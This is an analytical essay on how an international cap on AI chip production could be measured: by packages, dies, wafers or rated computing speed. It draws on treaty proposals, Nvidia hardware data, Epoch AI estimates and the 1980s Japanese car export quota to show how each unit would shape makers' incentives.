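# Counting a cap on AI chip production: chips, wafers or computing capacity

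## What a chip production cap limits and the units it can use

A cap on AI chip production limits how much chipmakers may produce in a given period, usually a year. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the matrix arithmetic behind modern AI. Researchers commonly use Nvidia's H100 as the reference chip for comparisons. Developers link thousands of AI chips to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it performs well, and they need more chips to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. More capable models have generally taken more arithmetic to train, so people who want to slow or stop AI development have looked for ways to govern the chips, including capping production. No country has imposed a cap, but research papers and draft treaties have proposed it.

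A production cap applies at the factory, earlier than several better-known policies that act on the same hardware. Export controls restrict who may buy a chip. According to the Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would outlaw building additional AI computing power in the United States. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would make AI companies use all their computing to run inference for outside users.

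A cap also needs a unit, which is hard to choose. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the aim as preventing "more and better AI chips". A limit on the number of chips prevents more of them from being made but doesn't stop them from getting better. Each hardware generation does more arithmetic per chip, so the same number of chips provides more computing power every few years.

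### From wafer to server

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) prints many copies of the same rectangular circuit on the disc. Each copy is called a die. Some dies are faulty, and the share that works is called the yield. Yield varies widely between factories. PauseAI's *building the pause button* reports that yields are low at SMIC, the Chinese foundry, which makes AI chips without the most advanced printing machines. Two foundries can therefore start the same number of wafers and finish with very different numbers of usable dies.

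AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, in separate factories from those that make the logic dies. Packaging joins one or more logic dies and several HBM stacks on a shared base, in a process that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC calls CoWoS. Buyers call the finished package a "chip". Technicians test it, mount it on a board with others and build the boards into servers.

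*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists nearly the same stages for inspectors to monitor: HBM fabrication, logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors could count production at any of them. Servers are the worst unit, because one server may hold eight H100s while another, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, holds 72 newer processors. The other units are all plausible, but they give conflicting results. The table compares what one wafer yields under three chip designs, using invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

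| Count taken | Design A: one die, five memory stacks | Design B: two dies, eight memory stacks | Design C: like B, but each die is a quarter faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Working dies | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Packages | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Memory stacks | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Total rated speed (thousand trillion operations per second) | 60 | 60 | 75 |

Suppose a treaty allows this maker 60 packages. With design A, the maker uses one wafer and delivers 60 units of speed. With design B, it can use two wafers and deliver 120 units within the same limit. The change from B to C is even harder to see, because computing power rises by a quarter while every physical count stays the same.

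Counting at the factory appeals to treaty drafters because there are few factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors would need to monitor fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Scher and colleagues say TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips for AI, and think only two or three plants run the generation of its process used for most AI chips. They add that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, so the TSMC figure does not describe the whole world. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges it considerably easier to track new chips than to find those already sold, though it also raises the speculative possibility of a manufacturing method that needs no giant plant.

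AI chips are made in only a few factories, but those factories also make phone processors, so a cap still needs a definition of an AI chip. In their notes on production, Scher and colleagues write that inspectors can easily tell the two apart, because current AI chips carry a lot of HBM and have specialised matrix circuits. In their notes on definitions, they concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. There they avoid the problem by regulating clusters. If a group of chips can do AI work and its combined speed passes a threshold, the owner must accept monitoring, whatever the chips are called. A production cap can't avoid the problem this way, because someone has to decide whether each package counts towards the cap.

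### FLOP, FLOP/s and the chips already in service

The last row of the table counts speed, and two similar abbreviations are easy to confuse here. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the individual calculations that a computer does on numbers with a fractional part. It is an amount, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of those operations per second. The difference is like that between litres and litres per minute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOP for the work that goes into a training run and the rate, which it writes as FLOPS, for the capacity of a chip or a cluster.

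The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any training run above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit any above 10^24. They calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, assuming that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers and spend half of their peak capacity on useful work. A chip's speed depends on the number format, so any statement of that speed needs to specify the format. An H100 runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so by the same arithmetic the 7.3 days become nearly 15.

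A chip's rated speed is set when it is made, but the number of operations it performs depends on its owner, who may run it day and night for five years or leave it unused. A production cap therefore cannot limit FLOP in the sense used in training thresholds. At most, it can limit the total rated FLOP/s that makers supply. The sum of those ratings over a period is called *delivered FLOP*, a misleading name because it is a total of speeds, not of the operations the chips later carry out (*operations performed*). The usual measure is dense 16-bit FLOP/s, which is a chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, excluding the speedup some chips gain by skipping zeros. On that measure, Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion operations per second, so a chip with twice that speed counts as two.

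A yearly cap also doesn't affect chips already in service. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch could trace to the company that owns them. In an interview in Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 chips over probably four to six months. That is about 0.5% of the chips Epoch counted. The ratio is rough because those chips differ widely in speed, but even a cap of zero on new production would leave enough hardware for many training runs of that size.

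This is why Koopmanschap and Barten divide control of hardware into three jobs: keeping monitored chips from forbidden work, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. They place production caps under the second. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so old chips can't be ignored even if new chips soon far outnumber them. That seems right for a treaty meant to prevent any forbidden training run. For a cap meant only to slow the growth of the total, the share matters a great deal, and constant yearly output will still add to the installed stock until as many chips are retired each year as are delivered.

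### Who has proposed a limit, and in what unit

Production caps are rare even in proposals for strict controls. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and verification studies for international AI agreements and found that two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, include a cap on chip production. Six of the eight include some form of production tracking. The comparison leaves out documents that propose only a single policy, so it is not a complete count, but it suggests that tracking chip production has much more support than capping it.

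Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a fuller scheme. National and international authorities define a "high-performance" AI chip by its compute density (speed for its size), its memory bandwidth or its results on a standard benchmark such as MLPerf. Countries then allot quotas to their own manufacturers under an international agreement, and a manufacturer needs a licence to produce above set thresholds. Governments may adjust the quotas in response to risk assessments, demand, geopolitics and existing stockpiles. Manufacturers that exceed their quota face fines, losing their licence or being cut off from essential supplies. Al Ramiah and colleagues model the scheme on the yearly quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances and on the output targets of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC.

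The scheme gives no figure for the cap and is vague about its unit, which would matter in practice. It uses density, bandwidth and benchmark scores to determine whether a chip falls under the quota, but not how much of the quota the chip uses. On the plainest reading, every chip above the threshold counts as one, however far above it the chip is. Makers would record each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, so the evidence would be in wafers rather than chips. To convert wafers to chips, an inspector needs the yield and the number of dies per package, both of which the maker knows far better than the inspector does.

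Scher and colleagues treat a production cap as optional. Their proposed treaty lets production continue under monitoring, halts it at any plant where monitoring is not feasible, and allows an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to limit "total annual production of AI chips". The Council acts by consensus, so either country could block such a limit. The limit is meant to stop any party from stockpiling hardware, leaving the agreement and racing to build superintelligence before the others can react. Production should be enough to replace ageing chips and allow "modest expansion for approved applications".

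Here too the treaty does not specify a unit, so "replace" could mean two things. If a data centre retires 1,000 old chips and the Council allows 1,000 new ones, the centre ends up with more computing power than before. If the Council allows only as much rated speed as the centre gave up, the centre gets fewer than 1,000 new chips. The treaty already measures clusters in H100-equivalents, with a limit of 16 for unmonitored ones. The second reading could use the same unit, but the treaty does not apply it to production.

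The notes to the treaty also include a fallback, which is to ban all new AI chips if it proves infeasible to monitor production and prevent smuggling. A ban would forgo any benefits from those chips, but it has one technical advantage over any quota, because zero wafers, zero packages and zero FLOP/s are the same limit. It would still need a definition of an AI chip and some inspection of plants that continue to make other products.

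The prominent calls of 2026 to "pace" frontier AI are about models and research. According to a summary by the Washington think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a July letter asking for the capacity to pace automated AI research. In a September essay quoted in Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asked companies to improve their models more slowly. Neither account includes a request to limit chip output.

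### Four questions to put to a unit

A treaty could set the cap in wafers, packages, memory stacks or rated speed. To choose among them, a drafter needs to know what each unit limits, what it leaves free to grow, how producers would respond, and how easily an outsider can observe it.

The first two questions are mostly arithmetic, as in the table above. The third is about incentives. Chip companies already redesign their products every year or two, and a quota changes which design is most profitable. If each package uses up one unit of allowance, a maker will want to build the most valuable package it can. If each wafer does, the maker will want to get the most out of every square centimetre of silicon. A unit that looks adequate for today's products may therefore fail for the products that companies design in response to it. On the fourth question, wafers are physical objects in known buildings,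 so a camera can count them, while rated speed is a claim that somebody has to test or take on trust.

A proposal from October 2026 is a good test case because it limits chips by type and sets no quota. More than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, the Spanish text of their op-ed, that factories would stop making chips capable of training and continue making chips that can only run approved models. The older chips would leave service as the new ones arrived. In the Nautilus interview, the philosopher Wesley Holliday says that an inference-only chip restricts certain operations that training requires.

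The rule holds the output of training-capable chips at zero. It deliberately lets inference grow without limit, because its proponents see the economic benefit there. Producers would try to stretch the definition, since a chip that can run many models is worth more to customers than one that can run only a single model, and any added generality brings a chip closer to being useful for training. Eichengreen and colleagues argue that a pause would also make single-model chips more attractive. Chips with one model wired into the circuit already exist, but frontier models have changed too fast for them to be profitable. Counting chips would hardly help inspectors, because whether a package is lawful depends on what its circuits can do. They would have to examine the design, test samples, and then check that the factory is making the design they approved.

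## Counting chips

An ordinary quota, unlike the hardwired pause, would let makers sell any design and limit only how many chips they produce. The finished chip is the obvious unit to count, although even Nvidia has had trouble deciding what one chip is. It is the obvious unit because customers order chips, companies boast about how many they have installed, and inspectors can physically examine them.

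### What counts as one chip

An H100 has a single logic die. Its successor, the B200, has two, joined so closely that software treats them as one processor. In March 2025 Nvidia announced a four-die package, Rubin Ultra, for the second half of 2027, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU*. Cerebras, a Californian company, leaves most of a wafer uncut to make a single processor. A quota of 1,000 chips that didn't define "chip" would allow 1,000 of any of these.

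Nvidia's names for its server racks show how easily a chip count can change. The company sold its Blackwell rack, which holds 72 packages of two dies each, as the NVL72. At the March 2025 event its chief executive, Jensen Huang, apologised and said that Nvidia would count dies from then on. The next-generation Rubin rack therefore became the NVL144, although it too would hold 72 two-die packages. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on data-centre hardware, recorded that Nvidia was calling the Rubin rack "NVL72" at a trade show in January 2026. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026) confirms that the company had gone back to counting packages, apparently because the new names differed too much from the old ones. If a treaty had set its limit in "GPUs" (graphics processing units, the usual name for Nvidia's AI chips) and let Nvidia define the term, the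 number of packages it allowed would have halved in March 2025 and doubled again within ten months, with no change to the hardware.

Counting dies produces strange results, though it looks more precise than counting packages. AMD's MI300X does its arithmetic on eight small dies and is about a third faster than an H100, at least on 8-bit numbers. It would use eight units of a die quota, while the H100 and the Cerebras wafer would use one each. AMD would then have good reason to merge its small dies into large ones, which would do nothing to limit computing power. Counting packages is also crude, but it at least corresponds to what the customer buys.

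A workable definition might therefore count each sealed package as one chip, however many dies it holds, if it has passed its final test and contains at least one logic die built for matrix arithmetic. Counting after the test keeps faulty packages from using up the quota, though inspectors would have to see the rejects destroyed.

The words "built for matrix arithmetic" would still cause arguments. Nvidia's Rubin platform has seven kinds of new chip, and most are general-purpose processors or networking parts that a treaty could leave out. The seven also include the Groq 3, which Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) describes as a dedicated inference accelerator. It counts under this wording, but its maker would presumably ask for an exemption on the grounds that customers don't train models on it.

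### How quickly one chip improves

The table shows how much computing power one chip provides and how quickly that amount grows, using the dense 16-bit speed of each of Nvidia's main data-centre generations. The speeds up to the B200 are Nvidia's ratings. The Rubin figure is calculated from an Nvidia specification that lists 160 exaFLOPS (160 billion billion operations per second) of 16-bit speed for a site with 40,000 Rubin packages, assuming that this is dense speed.

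| Chip | Year | Logic dies | Trillion FLOP/s per package | Trillion FLOP/s per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| V100 | 2017 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 312 | 312 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 989 | 989 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 2,250 | 1,125 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. From the P100 to Rubin, speed per package rose about 190-fold in ten years, or 1.7 times a year. Much of that came from a single step, because the V100 was the first to have circuits dedicated to matrix arithmetic and was six times as fast as the P100. From the V100 onwards the rate is about 1.47 times a year, and from the H100 onwards about 1.42. (These are 16-bit rates; at 8 bits Rubin's lead over the H100 is nearly ninefold instead of fourfold.)

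The last column helps explain the growth. A B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, but each of its dies is only 14% faster. Nearly all the gain came from putting a second die in the package.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found a faster rate. They fitted a trend to the 16-bit speed of the chips in 57 AI supercomputers that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they first ran, between 2019 and early 2025. That speed grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 1.7. They cite a lower estimate for AI chips in general, by Epoch AI and others, of 1.38 a year (1.28 to 1.48). They think the rates probably differ because the biggest machines mostly use leading chips rather than average ones.

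That can't be the whole explanation, because leading chips haven't improved by 1.6 times a year over the same period. The fastest system at the start of 2019, Summit, used V100s. The fastest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, used H100s and the closely related H200. The H100 has 7.9 times the performance of the V100, which works out to 1.4 times a year over about six years. At 1.6 times a year, the increase would have been about 18 times. Presumably several of the other large systems in 2019 still had chips much less powerful than the V100, and their owners were catching up. So annual growth of 1.4 to 1.5 times seems the better guess for the best chip on the market, and 1.6 times for the chips the largest buyers installed in those years.

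At either rate, a fixed quota on chips would not stop deliveries of computing power from growing. If the number of chips stays constant and speed per chip grows by a factor of 1.38 a year, yearly deliveries of computing power are five times as large after five years and 25 times as large after ten. At a factor of 1.6 a year, they are ten times as large after five years and 110 times as large after ten. To keep yearly deliveries constant, a regulator would have to cut the number of chips by 28% every year at the lower rate and by 38% at the higher. Pilz and colleagues also found that the number of chips in the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, the same as the speed of each chip, so freezing the number would have removed only one of two equal sources of growth.

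### What the other companies make

Nvidia's flagships are only part of a year's production, and a chip quota would count every other chip the same as a flagship. The next table shows the capacity per chip in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing the combined capacity in Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates by the number of chips. The figure for Google's Ironwood is instead based on the speed given in Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second. These H100-equivalents compare 8-bit speeds, as is usual in sales statistics. The last column assumes that each chip, like the H100, runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its figures are approximate.

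| Chip | Designer | H100-equivalents per chip (8-bit) | Approximate dense 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia, for China | 0.15 | 150 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 | 200 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 | 350 |
| TPU v5p | Google | 0.46 | 460 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 670 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 760 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 | 920 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 | 1,300 |
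| Ironwood (TPU v7) | Google | 2.33 | 2,300 |

In the first quarter of 2024, customers could buy both the H20 and the MI300X, which was almost nine times as fast as the H20. A unit quota therefore leaves a lot of room for computing capacity to grow even without new chip designs, because makers can stop producing the slower chips and make more of the faster ones.

Google's average chip has become more powerful even without a quota. Google gets its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) through Broadcom, which helps design them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Capacity per chip therefore rose by about 21%, from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5. Google's Ironwood TPU is worth 2.33, so some of the third-quarter chips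 were probably faster than Ironwood.

With a quota fixed at the second quarter's 485,000 chips, the same shift in products would have raised capacity from 1 million to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in three months. The published figures are rounded, and small errors in them can noticeably change the estimated rise in capacity per chip. If units rose by between 60% and 70% and total capacity by between 90% and 110%, capacity per chip rose by between 12% and 31%. One quarter's rise is also a poor basis for a yearly rate, because average capacity per chip jumps when a new model replaces an old one and then stays flat for a while.

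Epoch AI's estimates for the last quarter of 2023 add up to about 403,000 TPUs, with a total capacity of 84,000 H100-equivalents. For the last quarter of 2024, the totals were 609,000 TPUs and 283,000 H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by half while capacity more than tripled, so the average TPU became 2.2 times as powerful, as Google bought fewer v5e chips and more of the v5p and the new v6e. If a quota had held Google to 403,000 TPUs a quarter and it had bought only v6e chips, it would have received about 373,000 H100-equivalents, more than it actually got from 609,000 chips. The estimates are uncertain (Epoch's 90% range for the v6e alone in the last quarter of 2024 runs from 118,000 to 242,000), but it is hard to doubt that capacity grew faster than the number of chips.

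### Why a unit quota favours better chips

All of that happened when makers were free to sell as many chips as they could make. A quota adds another reason to upgrade, because permission to sell one more chip becomes valuable. Economists call this value the quota premium, and it is the same for a cheap chip as for an expensive one.

Epoch AI estimates that an H100 costs $25,000 and a TPU v5e costs $2,700. The v5e provides a fifth of the computing capacity, so it costs about $13,600 per H100-equivalent, which makes it much the better deal if memory, networking and electricity are left aside. If a cap on the number of chips adds a premium of $10,000 to the price of each one, an H100 costs $35,000, while the same capacity in v5e chips costs about $64,000. Once the premium passes roughly $2,800, a company choosing on price would not spend its allowance on the v5e, even though the v5e is the cheaper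 way to make computing power.

*Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* (Feenstra 1993) gives the general version. Let *g* be the cost of making one unit of a product and *f* the amount of service a buyer gets from it. Both depend on the design. Without a quota, a firm picks the design with the lowest cost per unit of service, *g/f*. With a binding quota and a premium of λ, it picks the design with the lowest (*g* + λ)/*f*. Improving the design then pays as long as the percentage gain in service exceeds the extra cost as a percentage of *g* + λ, rather than of *g* alone. A tighter quota raises λ, so the firm builds more service into each unit.

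This derivation assumes that buyers care only about total service, meaning the number of units multiplied by the service from each. The assumption is questionable for cars, since a family that needs two small cars can't make do with one luxurious one. It fits AI chips better, because one fast chip can usually replace two slow ones and may even be preferable, since it needs less networking. If so, the pressure to upgrade should be stronger for chips than for the products economists have studied.

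A quota on the number of chips might not speed up the underlying technology much, because makers already have strong reasons to build fast chips and new designs take years. But it would almost immediately affect which products they make, and later how many dies they put in each package. Nvidia planned its four-die package without any quota. Under a quota, a maker would want to put as many dies in each package as it could power and cool. A single "chip" can be as large as the Cerebras wafer.

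### Japanese cars in the 1980s

The best-studied example of such a limit began on 1 May 1981, when Japan agreed to restrict its car exports to the United States. American carmakers were losing sales and laying off workers, and Congress was considering quotas. The agreement capped the number of vehicles, initially at 1.68 million cars a year, or 1,832,500 vehicles including separate allowances for utility vehicles and Puerto Rico. Japan's trade ministry divided the limit among the manufacturers in fixed proportions.

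Feenstra (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, collected the prices of 22 Japanese car models and their features, including weight, length, horsepower, fuel economy, air conditioning and type of gearbox. He used a hedonic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much of a product's price each feature accounts for. He then measured each car's quality by the price the regression predicted from its features. Between 1980 and 1981, the average price of the Japanese cars rose by 19.8% and their quality by 6%.

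Some of that would have happened anyway, so Feenstra subtracted the changes in small American cars, whose prices rose by 11.4% and quality by 0.7%. That leaves a price rise of 8.4% due to the limit, of which 5.3 points, or about two-thirds, came from improvements in quality. The Toyota Cressida became heavier and more powerful, and the Datsun 810 Maxima gained air conditioning and an automatic gearbox as standard. These were among the most expensive models in the range, and their sales grew the fastest.

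Feenstra's own figures allow a calculation that is closer to the concern of a chip treaty. The number of Japanese cars in his sample fell by 3% from 1980 to 1981. Multiplying the number by the average quality gives a total that *rose* by about 3%. Fewer cars arrived, but they amounted to slightly more "car". (The limit covered only the last nine months of 1981, so the match is imperfect.)

One year of data can't separate the limit's effect from other causes. The economist Mordechai Kreinin, who commented on the paper, pointed out that American demand was also falling and that Japan's share of the market barely changed, from 23.2% to 23.0%, so the limit may have held back fewer cars than Feenstra supposed. He also thought the quality estimate was too low, because the regression left out things like better carpets and seat covers.

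Later work strengthens the case that the limit mattered. *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra, 1988) compared Japanese cars with Japanese compact trucks, which faced a 25% tariff but no limit on numbers. A percentage tariff rises with a vehicle's price, so it gives manufacturers no particular reason to upgrade. From 1979 to 1985 the cars improved substantially, while the evidence for the trucks was ambiguous. The timing also fits. In Feenstra's 1993 index, the quality of Japanese cars rose by 1.3% in the year before the limit and 7.4% in the year it began. By 1985, quality was 26% above its 1980 level and prices were 49% higher.

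One result in the same paper points the other way. Feenstra estimated the quota premium at $434 per car in 1981 and $1,096 in 1984. For 1985 he couldn't distinguish it from zero, yet quality still rose by 3.7% that year. Either some of the improvement had other causes, or manufacturers were selling designs they had begun when the limit was tighter. Aizcorbe (2007) describes her own evidence from before 1986 as inconclusive, though consistent with limits that actually restricted sales.

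The car studies are much better evidence for the direction of the effect on chips than for its size. Cars under the limit improved by less than 5% a year on average, while AI chips improve by about 40% a year without a limit. A response like the Japanese one would add little to that trend. The response could well be larger for chips, because a chipmaker can double the speed of a package by adding dies, and a carmaker has no comparable option.

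The upgrading was also wasteful. Feenstra calculated that between a quarter and a third of the value of the added features was lost in most years, because buyers valued them at less than they cost. A chip quota would similarly push makers towards designs that cost more per unit of computing power than the ones they would otherwise choose, while still letting total computing power grow.

### The advantages of a simple count

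The car limit held almost exactly in its first year. According to American statistics, 1,833,300 Japanese vehicles arrived against the permitted 1,832,500, a difference of 0.04%. Officials didn't need to know anything about engines to administer the limit, and they wouldn't need to know how chips work to administer one on chips. Each package can carry a serial number, and an inspector can compare the serial numbers of chips leaving the test line with those arriving at server factories. Nobody has to agree on a number format or a benchmark, and a maker can't understate its production by quoting a lower speed.

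Counts are also less sensitive to mistakes about which models a company is making. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that in January 2026 the group raised its estimate of the number of Google's TPUs by 5% and its estimate of their capacity by 36%, mainly because it now thought Google had moved to the newer models sooner than it had assumed.

Chips are still hard to count from outside the factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip, so the group has to infer unit numbers from revenue, prices and comments in earnings reports. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after accounting for figures Amazon had disclosed. A treaty would require access to production records, whatever unit it used.

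A regulator who wants to keep the simple count could combine it with a maximum speed per chip. A limit of 400,000 chips, none faster than an H100, can't deliver more than 400,000 H100-equivalents, however the makers respond. The makers would probably all build up to the maximum speed, so the regulator should expect the full amount. Somebody would have to rate each model's speed, but only once per model and only to check that it doesn't exceed the maximum. The maximum would also rule out faster chips that use less electricity for the same work.

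## Counting wafers

The easiest way around a chip quota is to put more dies in each package. That wouldn't get around a wafer quota, because a package with more dies uses more of a wafer. Nvidia's four-die Rubin Ultra would use about a sixteenth of a wafer, and the Cerebras processor a whole one. Makers could still get more computing speed from each wafer by fitting more dies on it, increasing the share that work or making each die faster.

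### How many dies fit on a wafer

Engineers estimate the number of complete dies, *N*, with a short formula, which appears for example in a script for the chip-layout program KLayout:

*N* = π(*d*/2)²/*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. This overstates the number of whole dies, because the wafer is round and the dies are rectangular. The second term therefore subtracts the estimated number of incomplete dies around the edge, which is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die.

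Nvidia gives the area of the H100 die as 814 mm². For a 300 mm wafer, the first term is 70,686/814, or 86.8, and the second is 942/40.3, or 23.4. Subtracting the second from the first gives 63 complete dies, which cover less than three-quarters of the wafer. Smaller dies waste less of the edge, so a wafer of the same size holds 640 dies of 100 mm², which cover about 90% of it.

The formula is an approximation, and de Vries (2005) worked out corrections for dies of different sizes and shapes in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*. AnySilicon, a website for chip designers, recommends asking the foundry for the final number because the gaps between dies and the unused margin vary by factory. An inspector could instead count the 63 rectangular dies on a finished wafer, which takes no expertise.

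A treaty should also state the diameter of the wafer. A 450 mm wafer would hold 160 H100 dies, about two and a half times as many as a 300 mm wafer, though the industry gave up work on the larger size around 2017.

### How many of them work

Dust and small manufacturing errors leave defects scattered over the wafer, and a large die is more likely to contain one. A teaching slide from Worcester Polytechnic Institute shows a wafer with 13 large dies, of which 6 work (a yield of 46%), and another with 68 small dies, of which 60 work (a yield of 88%).

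Course notes from the University of North Dakota, *Chip Manufacturing Process (Cont.)*, give a standard formula:

yield = 1/(1 + *DA*)^*n*

*D* is the number of defects per unit of area, and *n* depends on the number of critical manufacturing steps. The formula comes from observations at factories, not from theory. Suppose that a factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and that *n* is 1 (both numbers are invented). An H100 die covers 8.14 cm², so its yield is 1/1.814, or 55%, and the wafer gives about 35 flawless dies. If the factory halves its defects, the yield rises to 71% and the wafer gives about 45 flawless dies, 29% more with the same chip design.

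A die doesn't have to be flawless to be sold. The H100 die contains 144 copies of the block that does its arithmetic, which Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor, and Nvidia sells the chip with either 132 or 114 of them switched on. A die with a few faulty blocks can therefore still become a top-grade H100. Spheron, a company that rents out AI chips, reports that Nvidia sells dies that can't reach 132 as the 114-block version. At the invented defect rate, Nvidia could therefore sell at least 35 dies from each wafer, and possibly many more.

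Salvaging dies in this way makes the working die an imprecise unit of computing capacity. In Nvidia's preliminary ratings, the 114-block version is 20% slower than the 132-block version, although both use the same 814 mm² of silicon. If enough dies had no defects, Nvidia could also switch on all 144 blocks and gain up to 9% in speed without using another wafer.

### Speed per wafer in each generation

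The table combines the number of dies per wafer with the 16-bit speed of each die. It leaves out defects, because Nvidia and TSMC don't publish yields for these chips. The areas and transistor counts up to the B200 come mostly from a presentation by two Nvidia engineers, Tirumala and Wong (2024), which gives a total of more than 1,600 mm² for the B200's two dies. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* puts each die at more than 800 mm². The calculation assumes that B200 and Rubin dies are the same size as the H100's.

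| Chip | Year | TSMC process | Dies per wafer | Transistors per die (billion) | Thousand trillion FLOP/s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 63 | 21 | 8 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 62 | 54 | 19 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4N | 63 | 80 | 62 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4NP | 63 | 104 | 71 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 63 | up to 168 | 126 |

The transistor count for Rubin is the least certain number in the table. It comes from AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, which gives 336 billion for the whole package, including two smaller dies that handle connections.

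Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips show the advantage of counting wafers. If Nvidia had switched from the H100 to the B200, the computing power it delivered would have risen by 128% under a fixed quota of packages but by only 14% under a fixed quota of wafers, because each B200 uses two large dies made with a process similar to the H100's.

Rubin is less reassuring, because Nvidia moved to a newer process and speed per wafer rose by 78% in one generation. Speed per wafer doubled in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, or 19% a year, and rose 16-fold in the nine years from the V100 to Rubin, or 36% a year. With a fixed number of wafers, yearly deliveries of computing capacity would be 2.4 times as large after five years at the lower rate and 4.7 times as large at the higher. To keep deliveries constant, a regulator would have to cut the number of wafers by 16% or 27% a year. These cuts are smaller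 than the ones a chip quota would need, but because the gains are so uneven, any fixed yearly cut would be too severe in some years and too mild in others.

A wafer cap would still remove much of the present growth in the computing power of AI chips sold. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That estimate uses 8-bit speeds, at which a Rubin wafer is 4.4 times as fast as an H100 wafer, not twice as fast. That gain took four years, so it averages only 1.45 times a year. Much of the growth must have come from elsewhere, presumably mainly from chipmakers using more wafers.

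### Where the gains come from

A chip gets faster when it has more transistors or when each transistor contributes more speed. The next table shows how much of the increase in 16-bit speed per die came from each.

| Step | Transistors per die | Speed per transistor | Speed per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | × 2.6 | × 0.97 | × 2.5 |
| A100 to H100 | × 1.48 | × 2.15 | × 3.2 |
| H100 to B200 | × 1.30 | × 0.88 | × 1.14 |
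| B200 to Rubin | up to × 1.62 | at least × 1.10 | × 1.78 |

The A100's gain over the V100 came entirely from its extra transistors. Nvidia attributes the H100's gain to 22% more arithmetic blocks, a doubling of each block's matrix speed, and a clock about 1.3 times as fast. The newer process provided the extra transistors and, according to Nvidia, helped raise the clock speed. Dividing the total gain of 3.2 by 1.48 for transistors and 1.3 for the clock leaves a factor of about 1.65, which comes from the design. Either a larger share of the transistors do matrix arithmetic, or they do it more efficiently.

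The number of matrix units explains little of this. The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia's "Hopper" GPU Architecture* lists 672 for the V100's generation, 512 for the A100's and 576 for the H100's. Instead, Nvidia made each unit much more powerful.

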